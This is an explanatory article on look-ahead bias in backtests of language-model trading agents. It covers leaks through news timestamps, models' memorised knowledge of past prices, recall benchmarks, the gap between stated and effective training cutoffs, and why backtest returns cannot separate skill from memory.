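# Look-ahead bias from training data in backtests of language-model trading agents

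## Backtests, language-model trading agents and training cutoffs

A backtest simulates a trading strategy on past market data to estimate what the strategy would have earned. The simulator goes through the period one day at a time, giving the strategy that day's prices and news and recording the trades it places. At the end, it adds up the gains and losses. Since about 2023, researchers have run backtests in which a large language model chooses the trades. A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a great deal of text, and can therefore read a news story and answer questions about it.

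Look-ahead bias, a long-known problem in finance, occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available on the simulated date. Language models add a new source of this bias because the trading agent itself can contain the information. A model released in 2025 has learned from text about earlier years, including some that describes how the markets of 2022 turned out. In a backtest set in 2022, it may trade on that knowledge.

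Investors rely on backtests because a strategy that trades live needs years to build up a record and can lose its backers' money in the meantime. They therefore usually run the backtest first and use it to decide who gets funded. Li, Wang and Ma (2026) argue in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that an undetected bias in the backtest leads to misallocated capital and losses in live trading.

### One decision of a trading agent

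A trading agent is a program that gives a language model prices, news and its current holdings, asks it for orders, and executes them in a market or a simulator. The survey *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, and counts 80 systems whose orders researchers have tested in a backtest, a simulation or a live market.

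Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built rta-bench-1, a benchmark that runs a simple version of the loop on 56 large US stocks. The agent starts with $100,000 and decides what to trade after every fifth market close. Each time, the program collects the data and writes a prompt with three parts. One describes the market's trend and volatility and gives it a label such as "risk-off". Another lists the agent's cash and positions. The longest gives a line of figures for each stock (recent returns, distance from its moving averages, trading volume) and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours.

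The model replies once with a list of orders in a fixed format, such as buying one stock up to a given share of the account or selling half of another. If the list is empty or the program cannot parse the reply, the agent keeps what it has. Orders fill at the next morning's opening price. Wang charges 5 basis points (0.05%) plus a tenth of the overnight price gap, plus a term for the order's own effect on the market. If a stock closes at $100 and opens at $101, buying $10,000 of it costs about $15 on top of the higher price, before that last term. The simulator then moves forward five trading days and the loop starts again.

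Most published designs put more machinery around the model. Five of them turn up repeatedly in the research on look-ahead bias:

- FinMem, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FinMem*, stores summaries of news and company reports in layers that fade at different speeds, and retrieves the most relevant ones before it decides to buy, sell or hold a single stock.
- FinAgent, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Foundation Agent for Financial Trading*, reads price charts as images alongside numbers and news, and can call on outside tools and established trading rules.
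- *QuantAgent* (2024) has the model write code for trading signals; one loop drafts and criticises the code, and an outer loop tests it on the market and feeds back the results.
- FinCon, as the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes it, has a manager agent that gathers its analysts' findings, places the trades, and rewrites its investment beliefs in words after gains and losses.
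- TradingAgents, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *TradingAgents*, imitates a whole trading firm, with analysts who write reports, a bullish and a bearish researcher who debate, a trader, and a risk team. A single prediction takes 11 calls to a language model.

### Return, risk and skill

The simplest measure of a trading agent's performance is total return, which is the change in the portfolio's value divided by its initial value. Some papers compute it differently. Yu and colleagues, for example, add up daily logarithmic returns, so their percentages are not quite comparable to simple returns.

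The Sharpe ratio sets the return against the risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (what cash earns in short-term government debt), divided by the volatility of returns:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - R_f}{\sigma_R}$$

A portfolio that averages 8% a year above the risk-free rate with 16% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Xiao and colleagues regard values above 2 as very good and above 3 as excellent. Their backtest of January to March 2024 gave Sharpe ratios between 5.60 and 8.21 on three stocks. They acknowledge that these were higher than they expected, and after rechecking the calculation they attributed them to a period with few pullbacks. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute them to a short window in which all three stocks rallied. That explanation fits Google and Amazon but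 not Apple, where the backtest's Sharpe ratio was highest even though, according to Xiao and colleagues' table, an investor who simply held the stock lost 5.2% over those weeks.

A high return also says little about skill if the whole market went up. Analysts therefore regress the portfolio's returns on the market's:

$$R_t - R_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta\,(R_{m,t} - R_{f,t}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $R_m$ is the market's return and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Beta is the part of the portfolio's movement that follows the market. With a beta of 0.5, a portfolio tends to move half a percent when the market moves one percent. Alpha is the return that remains after the regression accounts for the market and, in fuller versions, for investment styles. Wang adds company size, growth stocks and momentum (the tendency to hold recent winners). In 2022 a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index lost 18.6%, and all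 six models in Wang's test lost less on average. They lost less because they kept more of the account in cash, which lowered their betas, not because they picked better stocks.

Alpha is hard to establish from a short record. The typical one-year run in Wang's study had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points on its yearly alpha. An agent would therefore need to beat the return expected from its exposures by about 14 points to rule out chance, and none of the 91 runs did.

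Some studies test the model's forecasts with a long-short portfolio instead of an agent that manages an account. The portfolio buys the stocks with the best forecasts and shorts those with the worst. Shorting a stock means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. If the bought stocks rise 3% and the shorted ones rise 1%, the portfolio gains about 2% on the amount held on each side. Market-wide moves largely cancel out, so the return depends mainly on whether the model ranked the stocks correctly.

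### The training cutoff and two meanings of "out-of-sample"

Every language model has a training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, according to its developer. The cutoff divides history into a pre-cutoff period, which the model may have read about, and a post-cutoff period, which it cannot have read about if the stated date is right. Among Wang's six models, Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B has a cutoff of December 2023, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 of July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna of February 2026. A test on the year 2026 is therefore wholly post-cutoff for Llama and Haiku 4.5 but only partly so for Luna. The years 2020 and 2022 are pre-cutoff for all six models.

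In ordinary finance, "in-sample" data is the data used to build or tune a strategy, and "out-of-sample" data is held back to test it. Research on language models often uses the same terms for the periods before and after the model's training cutoff, as Li, Wang and Ma do. A test can therefore be out-of-sample in the first sense but not in the second. Yu and colleagues filled FinMem's memory with data from August 2021 to October 2022, then tested it on the following six months. Those months were new to the agent's memory, but GPT-4-Turbo, the underlying model, may have been trained on data from them, regardless of how the test data was split.

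The FinMem test was not strictly held out in the older sense either. Yu and colleagues ran the agent with three attitudes to risk and, for each stock, reported the one with the highest return in the test period, which an investor could not have identified in October 2022.

### When the data leak the future

Data-side leakage occurs when future information enters a backtest through its inputs. A single headline with an inaccurate date can cause it.

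Wang gives a worked example from 2026. US stocks stop trading at 16:00 New York time, and many companies release their earnings shortly afterwards. Suppose a headline appears at 16:05. A backtest that joins news to prices by calendar date puts this headline in the same row as that day's 16:00 closing price. A simulated trader can then read the news and buy at a price from five minutes before it appeared.

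Wang applied a simple rule to the 2026 headlines: buy for a day after a company beats estimates or raises its outlook, and sell short after a miss or a cut. When Wang matched news by calendar date and traded from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades. When Wang replayed each headline at its publication time and traded from the next open, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

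| | By calendar date, from the close | By publication time, from the next open |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 bp per trade | −6.7 bp per trade |
| The 178 headlines that appeared after the close | +103.0 bp per trade | −8.3 bp per trade |

The late headlines account for the difference. If each one led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the calendar-date version lost about 15 basis points each, and the rule's entire profit came from news that nobody could have traded on at the stated price.

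The example changes both the date of the news and the price of the trade, and the price matters a great deal. When Wang gave language-model agents the evening's headlines early but still filled their orders at the next open, they earned no more than before. Their total return differed by −1.4 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +1.9, because the opening price already reflected the news. So a calendar-date join does not inflate every backtest, but it is dangerous when the simulator also fills orders at the price from before the news.

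Other inputs leak future information in less obvious ways. Nguyen and Pham point to agents that search a database of past articles, where an imprecise timestamp can let a later article influence an earlier decision. The list of stocks can also introduce hindsight, because anyone who draws it up now knows which companies stayed large. Wang's 56 companies are all very large today, and in equal weights they returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund.

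All of these errors can be fixed in principle, because researchers can inspect the inputs. They can correct the timestamps, fill orders at prices that were still available, and use the list of companies as it stood at the time. Programs can also check a replay for such leaks automatically. Researchers do not take these precautions uniformly. Xia and colleagues found that a chronological data split was reported for 50 of the 80 systems they examined.

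### When the model itself carries the future

Even if a researcher ensures that every item in every prompt existed at the simulated moment, the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, still date from a later year. Li, Wang and Ma call the resulting error parametric look-ahead bias (the weights are the model's parameters) and note that it is "invisible to data-pipeline audits".

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, explain that the knowledge comes from web text, which contains both the day's news and later explanations of price moves, such as a remark that Nvidia surged 190% in 2023 on the boom in artificial intelligence. A correct replay would never place that remark in a prompt for January 2023. But if the training text included it, it helped to set the model's weights, and a prompt containing "Nvidia" and a date in January 2023 may be enough for the model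 to draw on it. The replay's log would not reveal the leak, because it would show only an order to buy and a prompt with no later information in it.

Xiao and colleagues write that TradingAgents decides only on data available up to each trading day, "eliminating look-ahead bias". This restriction covers the data given to the system, but not what its language models learned in training. The claim may still hold for GPT-4o, one of the models used, because the test period, early 2024, falls after the October 2023 cutoff that Li, Zeng and colleagues give for that model. It would not hold for the same test run on 2022, even with identical data-handling code.

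This evidence does not prove that an agent with a pre-cutoff backtest profited from memory. Models recall many past price moves, but a model can know a fact without using it. Li, Zeng and colleagues found that the returns of the five designs above fell by half or more after the cutoff, but returns can fall for other reasons too.

### What an investor would be paying for

According to Wang, thousands of agents already trade with their users' money. If one of them gained 20% in a backtest of 2022, and 15 of those points came from recall of how 2022 went, an investor who funds it today would get the same code, prompts and model but not the 15 points. Those points depended on text that people wrote after 2022 about that year, and no such text exists yet about the coming year. The agent would still place orders without that recall, and the investor would pay the trading costs.

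Running a longer backtest usually guards against a lucky result, since luck tends to average out. With language-model agents, it may make the result less reliable, because each year added before the training cutoff is another year the model may have memorized. Testing only on the months after the cutoff avoids this problem but leaves very little data. Across 26 runs on Wang's leaderboard, the median width of the 95% interval around a run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9, enough to include both a poor strategy and an excellent one.

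Switching to a newer model also shortens the period after the cutoff that is available for testing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had seen none of the period covered by Wang's 2026 test, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, has a cutoff of June 2026, so its training data overlaps with the first half. If the newer model does better over the full period, an investor cannot tell from the return alone whether it analyzes the market better or benefits from that overlap.

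## What language models remember about past markets

Training teaches a language model to link news of an event with later accounts of how prices reacted. Each time the model predicts a word, training adjusts its weights to make the word that actually followed more likely. Li and colleagues use the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. The first stories described the deal. Later ones reported that Tesla's shares had fallen by more than 15% and gave reasons, such as Musk's distraction and his forced sale of shares. A model trained in 2024 learned from both kinds of story, often with the company, the event and the price move in the same paragraph. Because information about the fall helps the model predict the words of the later articles, training strengthens the link between the event and its outcome.

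A model can absorb hindsight without memorizing any figures. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might call its tone optimistic, while a model that had also learned from accounts of the 2008 crisis might call it negative. This kind of hindsight is hard to measure, while recall of figures is easier to test because each question has a correct answer.

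### Prices and dates from memory

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, on its recall of market data. A typical question asked only for the closing value of the S&P 500 on a given date. In this kind of test, called a recall probe, the model gets just a name and a date, so any correct answer has to come from its weights. For dates after the cutoff, the prompt told the model that its training data ran to the end of 2025, which presumably made it more likely to guess. It still declined to answer for 62 of 354 trading days.

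| Question | Average error, January 1990 to September 2023 | Average error, October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average, daily close | 0.53% | 13.01% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
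| US GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points (6 quarters) |

Errors in the level of an index are a slightly misleading measure of what a model remembers. They became very large after the cutoff because the market kept rising while the model's guesses stayed too low. When the prompt also gave the two previous closes, the S&P 500 error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it, because the index seldom closes far from the previous day's level. The direction of the daily move distinguishes memory from guesswork better. With the two closes in the prompt, GPT-4o got the direction right on 80.8% of days before the cutoff and 54.4% after it.

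Even 80.8% understates the problem for most backtests, because it is an average over 33 years and GPT-4o remembers recent years much better. In a variant of the test, the prompt told the model to ignore everything after a set date, which hardly affected its recall. The results by period were:

| Period | S&P 500 direction correct | Average error in the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 59.3% | 1.39% |
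| 2000–2008 | 74.4% | 0.67% |
| 2009–2015 | 97.3% | 0.05% |
| 2016–2023 | 98.1% | 0.03% |

A backtest set in 2021 or 2022 falls entirely within the last row. The same pattern holds for macroeconomic figures. GPT-4o's average error on the monthly change in US payrolls was 66% over the whole period since 1990, but 0.00% over roughly the last ten years before the cutoff.

Recall also depends on how much people write about a company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sorted stocks into five groups by size, drew 50 from each group every year, and asked for month-end prices. From 2014 to the cutoff, the average error was 3.2% for the largest companies and 15.2% for the smallest. The direction was correct 79.5% of the time for the largest and 48.6% for the smallest, which is no better than chance. Trading-agent benchmarks tend to use very large companies, such as the 56 in Wang's rta-bench-1, so they test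 agents on the stocks that models remember best.

GPT-4o's accuracy varies widely even among the best-known technology companies. Its average error was 0.37% for Meta and 36.4% for Apple. Lopez-Lira and colleagues attribute the difference to Apple's much longer history, much of it from years with less text. Stock splits may be another cause. Apple has split its shares several times, while Meta never has, and charts drawn today scale down Apple's old prices to account for the splits. GPT-4o may have given these adjusted prices, since its answers for Apple were 35% too low on average.

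GPT-4o can also work out the date from the news. Given about nine undated front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, it named the right month for 90.4% of days before its training cutoff and the exact day for 47.0%. For days after the cutoff, those figures fell to 20.7% and 7.9%. A trading agent that reads the day's headlines may therefore be able to work out the date even if the prompt leaves it out.

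Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download, recalled the three US indices too. Its average errors were 2% to 4.5% before its cutoff and 14% to 18% after it. GPT-4o also recalled the main stock indices of the euro area, Britain, Japan and China, though less accurately than the American ones.

### How the question changes the answer

A model's recall of market data can look strong or weak depending on how a researcher asks for it. GPT-4o could give daily closes almost exactly, which is enough to work out monthly returns. Yet when Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked directly for the S&P 500's monthly return, the model got the sign right in 85.2% of months but was off by 3.4 percentage points on average. That is no better than its error after the cutoff, although the later sample has only 12 months. They therefore treat every recall test as a lower bound on what the model remembers.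 A correct answer proves that the model has the information, but the model may also have information that the question failed to bring out.

In a variant closer to what a trading agent does, they asked for a forecast instead of a closing level. Without recent prices in the prompt, GPT-4o still got the direction right on 74.3% of pre-cutoff days. With the two previous closes, it was right on 48.5% of them, about the same as after the cutoff. The other tests show that GPT-4o remembered those days, but it did not use that memory when given the closes. Trading prompts nearly always include recent prices, so this result weakens any direct inference from high recall to inflated profits. However, it covers only daily moves of an index, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that forecast accuracy can neither rule out memory nor prove skill.

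Some of the study's figures should not count as evidence of memory. When GPT-4o saw an individual stock's two previous month-end prices, it got the monthly direction right about 75% of the time before the cutoff and 72% to 76% of the time after it, across the five size groups. Memory cannot explain the later result, and that accuracy would be extraordinarily high for real forecasts, so the measure probably overstates the model's forecasting ability.

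### Evidence from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some researchers predict returns by feeding embeddings of news into an ordinary statistical model, without prompting a language model to assess the news. If the embeddings encode outcomes memorized during training, this method also has look-ahead bias.

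Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave an OpenAI embedding model unfinished sentences that named an economic series and a date but not the figure. They fitted a regression from the embeddings to the true figures over the previous five years and used it to predict the next figure. The predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with actual unemployment and 0.89 with actual inflation, compared with 0.39 and 0.33 for a five-year moving average. The embeddings had no predictive value for GDP growth.

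This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method with no memory of the figures could also do well. Unemployment and inflation usually change little from one month to the next, and neighbouring dates may well have similar embeddings, which would let the regression rely on figures from the most recent months. Such a method would do badly on GDP growth, which varies more, and this matches the result. In a control test, embeddings of the date alone predicted almost as well as embeddings of the full sentences. Lopez-Lira and colleagues take this as a sign that the embeddings link dates to economic conditions, but similar embeddings for neighbouring dates could also explain it. A harder test would have compared the predictions with a forecast that repeats the previous month's figure.

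Their other experiment avoids this objection. It used vec2text, a program that reconstructs a sentence from its embedding, on sentences stating the S&P 500's month-end close. In the most favourable number format, the program recovered 73.6% of the sentences that matched dates with their true values and 50.0% of those that mismatched them. This suggests that the true pairs had been learned in training. With inflation figures, however, there was almost no difference, and a wider search by the program reversed the result. Embeddings may hold some market history, but the evidence is much less clear than the evidence from asking models direct questions.

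### Blurred memories of the economy

In *Total Recall*, Federal Reserve economists Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found a vaguer memory of economic data in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the model for GDP growth, inflation, industrial production growth and unemployment as far back as the 1940s, repeating each question ten times and averaging the answers. The averages followed the broad business cycle but missed much of the quarterly movement in GDP. They were more accurate for inflation, a smoother series, and less accurate for distant decades.

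Its errors also grew in the last months before its April 2024 cutoff. Crane and colleagues warn that the sample is small, but plausibly suggest that the errors grew because people had not yet finished writing about 2023. Text about a period accumulates for years, so a model has seen less about the months just before its cutoff than a model with a later cutoff would have.

Blurred memory can leak the future in a way that exact memory would not. Crane and colleagues told Claude to recall GDP growth for a quarter $t$ using only data up to that quarter. They then compared two quantities:

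$$\varepsilon_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - \text{SPF}_{t}$$

Here $y_t$ is actual growth and $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's recollection, so $\varepsilon_t$ is its recall error. $\text{SPF}_t$ is what professional forecasters, surveyed in quarter $t$, expected for the following quarter, and $\omega_{t+1}$ is how far the outcome differed from their forecast. Nobody could have known that difference in quarter $t$, but it helped predict the model's recall errors, even after accounting for current growth and the forecast.

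Suppose growth was 2% in one quarter, forecasters expected 2% again, and growth in the next quarter was 4%. A model that blends neighbouring quarters might recall the first figure as 2.5%. In a backtest, its answer to a question about current conditions could then already reflect later ones. Crane and colleagues call this "some evidence" that the model does not fully follow the instruction, and suggest that giving it the actual data may reduce the effect.

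Claude's recall of publication dates was similarly imprecise. It could place a data release to within a couple of days, which is still enough of an error for a simulated trader to treat an unpublished inflation report as available. When the prompt said that treating an old report as current was as bad as treating an unpublished one as available, Claude made the first mistake less often and the second more often.

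### A memory audit of 2,000 questions

Li and colleagues focused on a shorter period than the recall tests above, January 2022 to June 2023, which their agent experiments also used. Their benchmark, spelled both FinLake-Bench and FinLeak-Bench in the paper, has 2,000 questions in four categories. The accuracies are averages over GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3.

| Category | Example | Scoring | Accuracy |
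|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Nvidia's close on 15 March 2022 | Full point within 1%, half within 3% | 85.37% |
| Market performance | The Dow stock that fell most on 5 January 2023 | Full point for a stock in the top or bottom 3%, half for 5% | 89.83% |
| Trend | Amazon's path over the four weeks from 1 April 2022 | Half a point for direction, half for size within 5% | 90.23% |
| Event impact | The effect of Musk's purchase of Twitter on Tesla's shares | Agreement with the actual reaction | 92.94% |

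Li and colleagues don't describe comparable questions about events after the models' training cutoffs, so it is unclear how much a model could score by guessing, though it is probably quite a lot in some categories. A model can infer from a question about the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank that shares fell, and a lucky guess at a trend earns half a point. Prices are much harder to guess. A model with no memory would rarely come within 3% of a stock's close on a particular day, so the 85.37% result for prices is the most convincing of the four, even though it is the lowest.

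### What happens when a model trains on the outcomes

Recall tests show that a model has certain information, but not how much that information changes its forecasts. To study this, Li and colleagues tested two small models before and after fine-tuning them (training them further) on market history. The training data covered the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average from January 2020 to December 2022. The test covered January to June 2022, so the fine-tuned models had already trained on the period they had to predict.

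Accuracy rose from 51.61% to 72.16% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and from 54.73% to 76.52% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On unseen data, their accuracy fell by 21.53% and 18.06%, respectively. These falls are relative, so a 21.53% fall would take a model from 50% accuracy to about 39%.

The experiment compares each model with itself before and after fine-tuning, so it gives good evidence that training on a period raises measured accuracy for that period without improving skill elsewhere. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary models, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of market data is far more concentrated than training on a vast collection of web pages that covers the same companies. The difference shows in the scores before fine-tuning, when both models did only slightly better than chance even though they came out in 2024 and had presumably been trained on text about early 2022.

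### Recall in the models of 2026

Newer measurements support the idea that small models remember little about market direction. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models only the name of a month and repeatedly asked which way the market had moved. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters were right in 43%, 48% and 50% of the months before their cutoffs, while Llama 3.1 70B was right in 68%. The other 11 models all beat chance, including the six from the 2026 generation, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The test covers only direction, so it does not show whether these models recall prices as exactly as GPT-4o did.

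Jia also examined whether a date alone changes a model's view of the same data. Each model made market calls from a month's US economic figures, first without the date and then with it. In all six 2026 models, adding the date made the calls more bearish in crisis months, such as late 2008, relative to calm ones. For a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, the gap between crisis and calm months widened by 23.7 percentage points. None of the three 2024 models with usable results showed a clear effect. One of them was Llama 3.1 70B, so a model that remembers a period does not necessarily use that memory when given the date. The newer models appear more exposed to this kind of hindsight, but Jia could not establish what changed between the generations.

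### Stated and effective cutoffs

Comparing a model's recall before and after its cutoff requires knowing when the cutoff was. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced a distinction between the reported cutoff, which the developer announces, and the effective cutoff, when the model's knowledge of a given source ends. The two often differed drastically. One reason is that developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated batches, and those batches contain a lot of older material. Programs that remove duplicate documents can also leave several outdated versions of a page.

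Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for models' effective cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They chose facts that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and searched for the dates at which a model's scores dropped. GPT-4o's scores dropped at the end of October 2023, which is consistent with OpenAI's stated cutoff and supports the dividing line that Lopez-Lira and colleagues used.

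Other models matched their stated cutoffs less closely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its scores dropped in September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and then to 0.05 after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model went through separate training stages with different text. Both 2022 and 2024 fall before its stated cutoff of January 2025, but a backtest over 2022 would probably benefit more from memory than one over 2024.

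A model's own answer about its training cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021, two years earlier than the point where its scores dropped, and the answer from xAI's Grok 4 was off by about a year.

Jia measured the same boundary on a market task, as the last month for which a model still named a direction in more than a tenth of its answers. The developers had published dates for seven of the models:

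| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 (two versions) | January 2025 | May and June 2024 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 |

Anthropic publishes two dates for its models, one for reliable knowledge and a later one for the end of the training data. The table uses the reliable-knowledge date. Wang gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is presumably the end of the training data. That is nine months after the point where Jia found that the model's recall stopped.

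The two methods agree reasonably well on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose last drop Pęzik and colleagues also place in June 2024, but they differ by two months on Llama 3.1. Measured dates are inexact too. Changing how randomly a model samples its answers moved one of Jia's cutoffs by four months.

When a model's effective cutoff is earlier than its stated cutoff, comparing returns before and after the stated date is a less sensitive test for memory. If a study counts the second half of 2025 as pre-cutoff for GPT-5.5, it includes six months that the model barely recalls, so it will probably understate how much memory contributes in earlier years. A backtest meant to exclude memory is safer if it starts after the later of the two dates, because a model that no longer answers direct questions about a month may still have trained on some text from it.

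## How remembered outcomes reach a trade, and why returns cannot reveal it

A model that remembers how a stock moved in 2022 does not necessarily trade on that memory in a backtest. GPT-4o could recall most daily moves of the S&P 500, but it did not appear to use this memory when Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave it the two previous closes and asked for a forecast. The size of the bias therefore depends on how much the model's memory affects its orders.

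### Remembering an outcome and using it

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, express this in a formula for a model's forecast of the next period:

$$\hat{\mu}_t = \mu(X_t) + \gamma\, L_t\, \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu(X_t)$ is the best possible forecast from the information available at the time, such as a headline. The surprise, $\varepsilon_{t+1}$, is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. $L_t$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the outcome for that company and date the model absorbed in training. $\gamma$ also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the model applies such memories when forecasting. If either is zero, the forecast contains no hindsight. If $L_t$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the forecast includes 40% of the surprise, and its expected squared error is 64% lower than that of a forecast without hindsight.

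Kodak is an example of a high $L_t$. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares traded up about 318%. When Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the jump, the model put almost all its probability on "up". This is weak evidence about $\gamma$, because an analyst who didn't know the outcome would probably also have read the loan as good news.

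Memory can also influence trades when a model cannot recall specific price moves. A model trained on many accounts of the artificial-intelligence boom may favour Nvidia in a backtest of January 2023 even if it cannot recall what the shares did in any given week. This bias towards companies and sectors that later did well is harder to detect, because testing the model's recall of daily price moves would miss it.

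Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, observed a lean of this kind in a benchmark built on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Their agents receive only prices, trading volumes and indicators derived from them, so any remark about a company's business must come from training. When tickers were visible, the model Step-3.5-Flash added to one position because the stock was a "defensive blue-chip". When aliases replaced the tickers, it declined to trade in all 25 cases, though it did trade under aliases in other setups, when it had a table of indicators or tools for looking up data.

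The names changed the agent's trades and reasons more than its results. When the agent used the research tools, its median return was −2.11% with real names and dates and −1.83% without them. When it used the table of indicators, the medians were −3.61% and −3.76%. A lean based on a company's reputation is look-ahead bias when that reputation rests on events after the simulated date. But investors in 2024 also knew which Chinese companies were blue chips, and an agent may fairly use that knowledge.

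*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tests agents around 598 earnings announcements and provides some evidence that memory affects profits. One agent, based on a Gemini model, earned 32.6 basis points per announcement when it saw the companies' names and the announcements fell before its training cutoff. After the cutoff, it lost 25.5 basis points. Market conditions explain part of such a drop, since a strategy of buying before every announcement made almost all its money in 2020. But the agent traded the same announcements with and without the companies' names, and the gain appeared only when it could see them. This suggests that the gain came from knowledge of the companies, although hiding a name can also remove knowledge that an investor would have had at the time.

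### Three agents with the same record

An invented example shows how much a little recall can add. Suppose an agent bets each day on whether a stock will rise or fall, and skill alone makes it right on 52% of days. It also remembers the outcome of 20% of the days in the backtest, with 90% accuracy, and uses that memory whenever it has it. Its hit rate is then

$$0.8 \times 52\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 59.6\%$$

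If the stock moves by 1% on an average day, and the moves are no larger on the days the agent gets right, an agent with a hit rate of $p$ earns an average of $(2p - 1) \times 1\%$ a day. That is 0.04% from skill alone and 0.192% with recall. Over 250 trading days, before costs and without compounding, the sum of returns rises from about 10% to about 48%. If every move is exactly 1% and cash earns nothing, the Sharpe ratio rises from about 0.6 to 3.1.

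Two other invented agents would produce the same backtest:

| Agent | Right by skill | Days recalled | Right in the backtest | Sum of returns in the backtest | Expected sum in a new year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill only | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% | 48% | 48% |
| Some skill, some recall | 52% | 20% | 59.6% | 48% | 10% |
| Recall only | 50% | 24% | 59.6% | 48% | 0% |

If the recalled days are scattered at random, an investor cannot use returns to tell these agents apart, however long the backtest. Measuring their recall helps but does not determine how much to subtract from their returns. The middle agent would have the same record if it remembered 40% of the days and used its memory on only half of them. A recall probe would then find twice as many remembered days as had affected its trades.

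The amount of recall in the example is plausible. With no other information, the middle agent would be right 58% of the time if it answered from memory when it could and tossed a coin on the other days. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a ticker and the dates of an earnings announcement, and it named the direction correctly for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. Earnings announcements attract more coverage than ordinary trading days, though, so recall of daily moves may be weaker.

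A short test after the cutoff may not reveal the difference either. Suppose the middle agent trades for another 60 trading days and its hit rate falls back to 52%. The standard error of a hit rate over 60 days is about 6.5 percentage points, so a standard one-sided test would detect the 7.6-point drop only about one time in three. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove this point in general and object to the common practice of using a small post-cutoff sample as a robustness check on a long pre-cutoff backtest. Similar results in the two periods are weak evidence that the model has no relevant memory.

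### The answer wanted and the answer observed

Lopez-Lira and colleagues set out the general problem by comparing two versions of the same model. Let $Q_t$ be a task that uses only information available at time $t$, such as choosing a portfolio from that day's news. The actual model has parameters $\theta$, which training produced from all the text collected, including text from after $t$. An imaginary model has parameters $\theta_t$, which the same training procedure would have produced from text up to $t$. Writing $\delta$ for the rule that picks the model's highest-scoring answer, the two answers are

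$$Y_t^\star = \delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t), \qquad Y_{\text{LLM}} = \delta_{\theta}(Q_t)$$

A backtest is meant to measure $Y_t^\star$, the answer of the model without hindsight, but it records $Y_{\text{LLM}}$.

A task is future-invariant if both versions of the model give the same answer, and future-variant otherwise. Researchers usually can't run the imaginary model, so Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened later.

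| Task on material from 2007 | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the revenue figure from a company report | Future-invariant | Later events do not change the printed figure |
| Judge the tone of an article about housing | Future-variant | The 2008 crisis makes optimism look misplaced |
| List the risks mentioned in an earnings call | Future-variant | Risks that later materialized stand out |
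| Choose a portfolio | Future-variant | Knowledge of the winners changes the choice |

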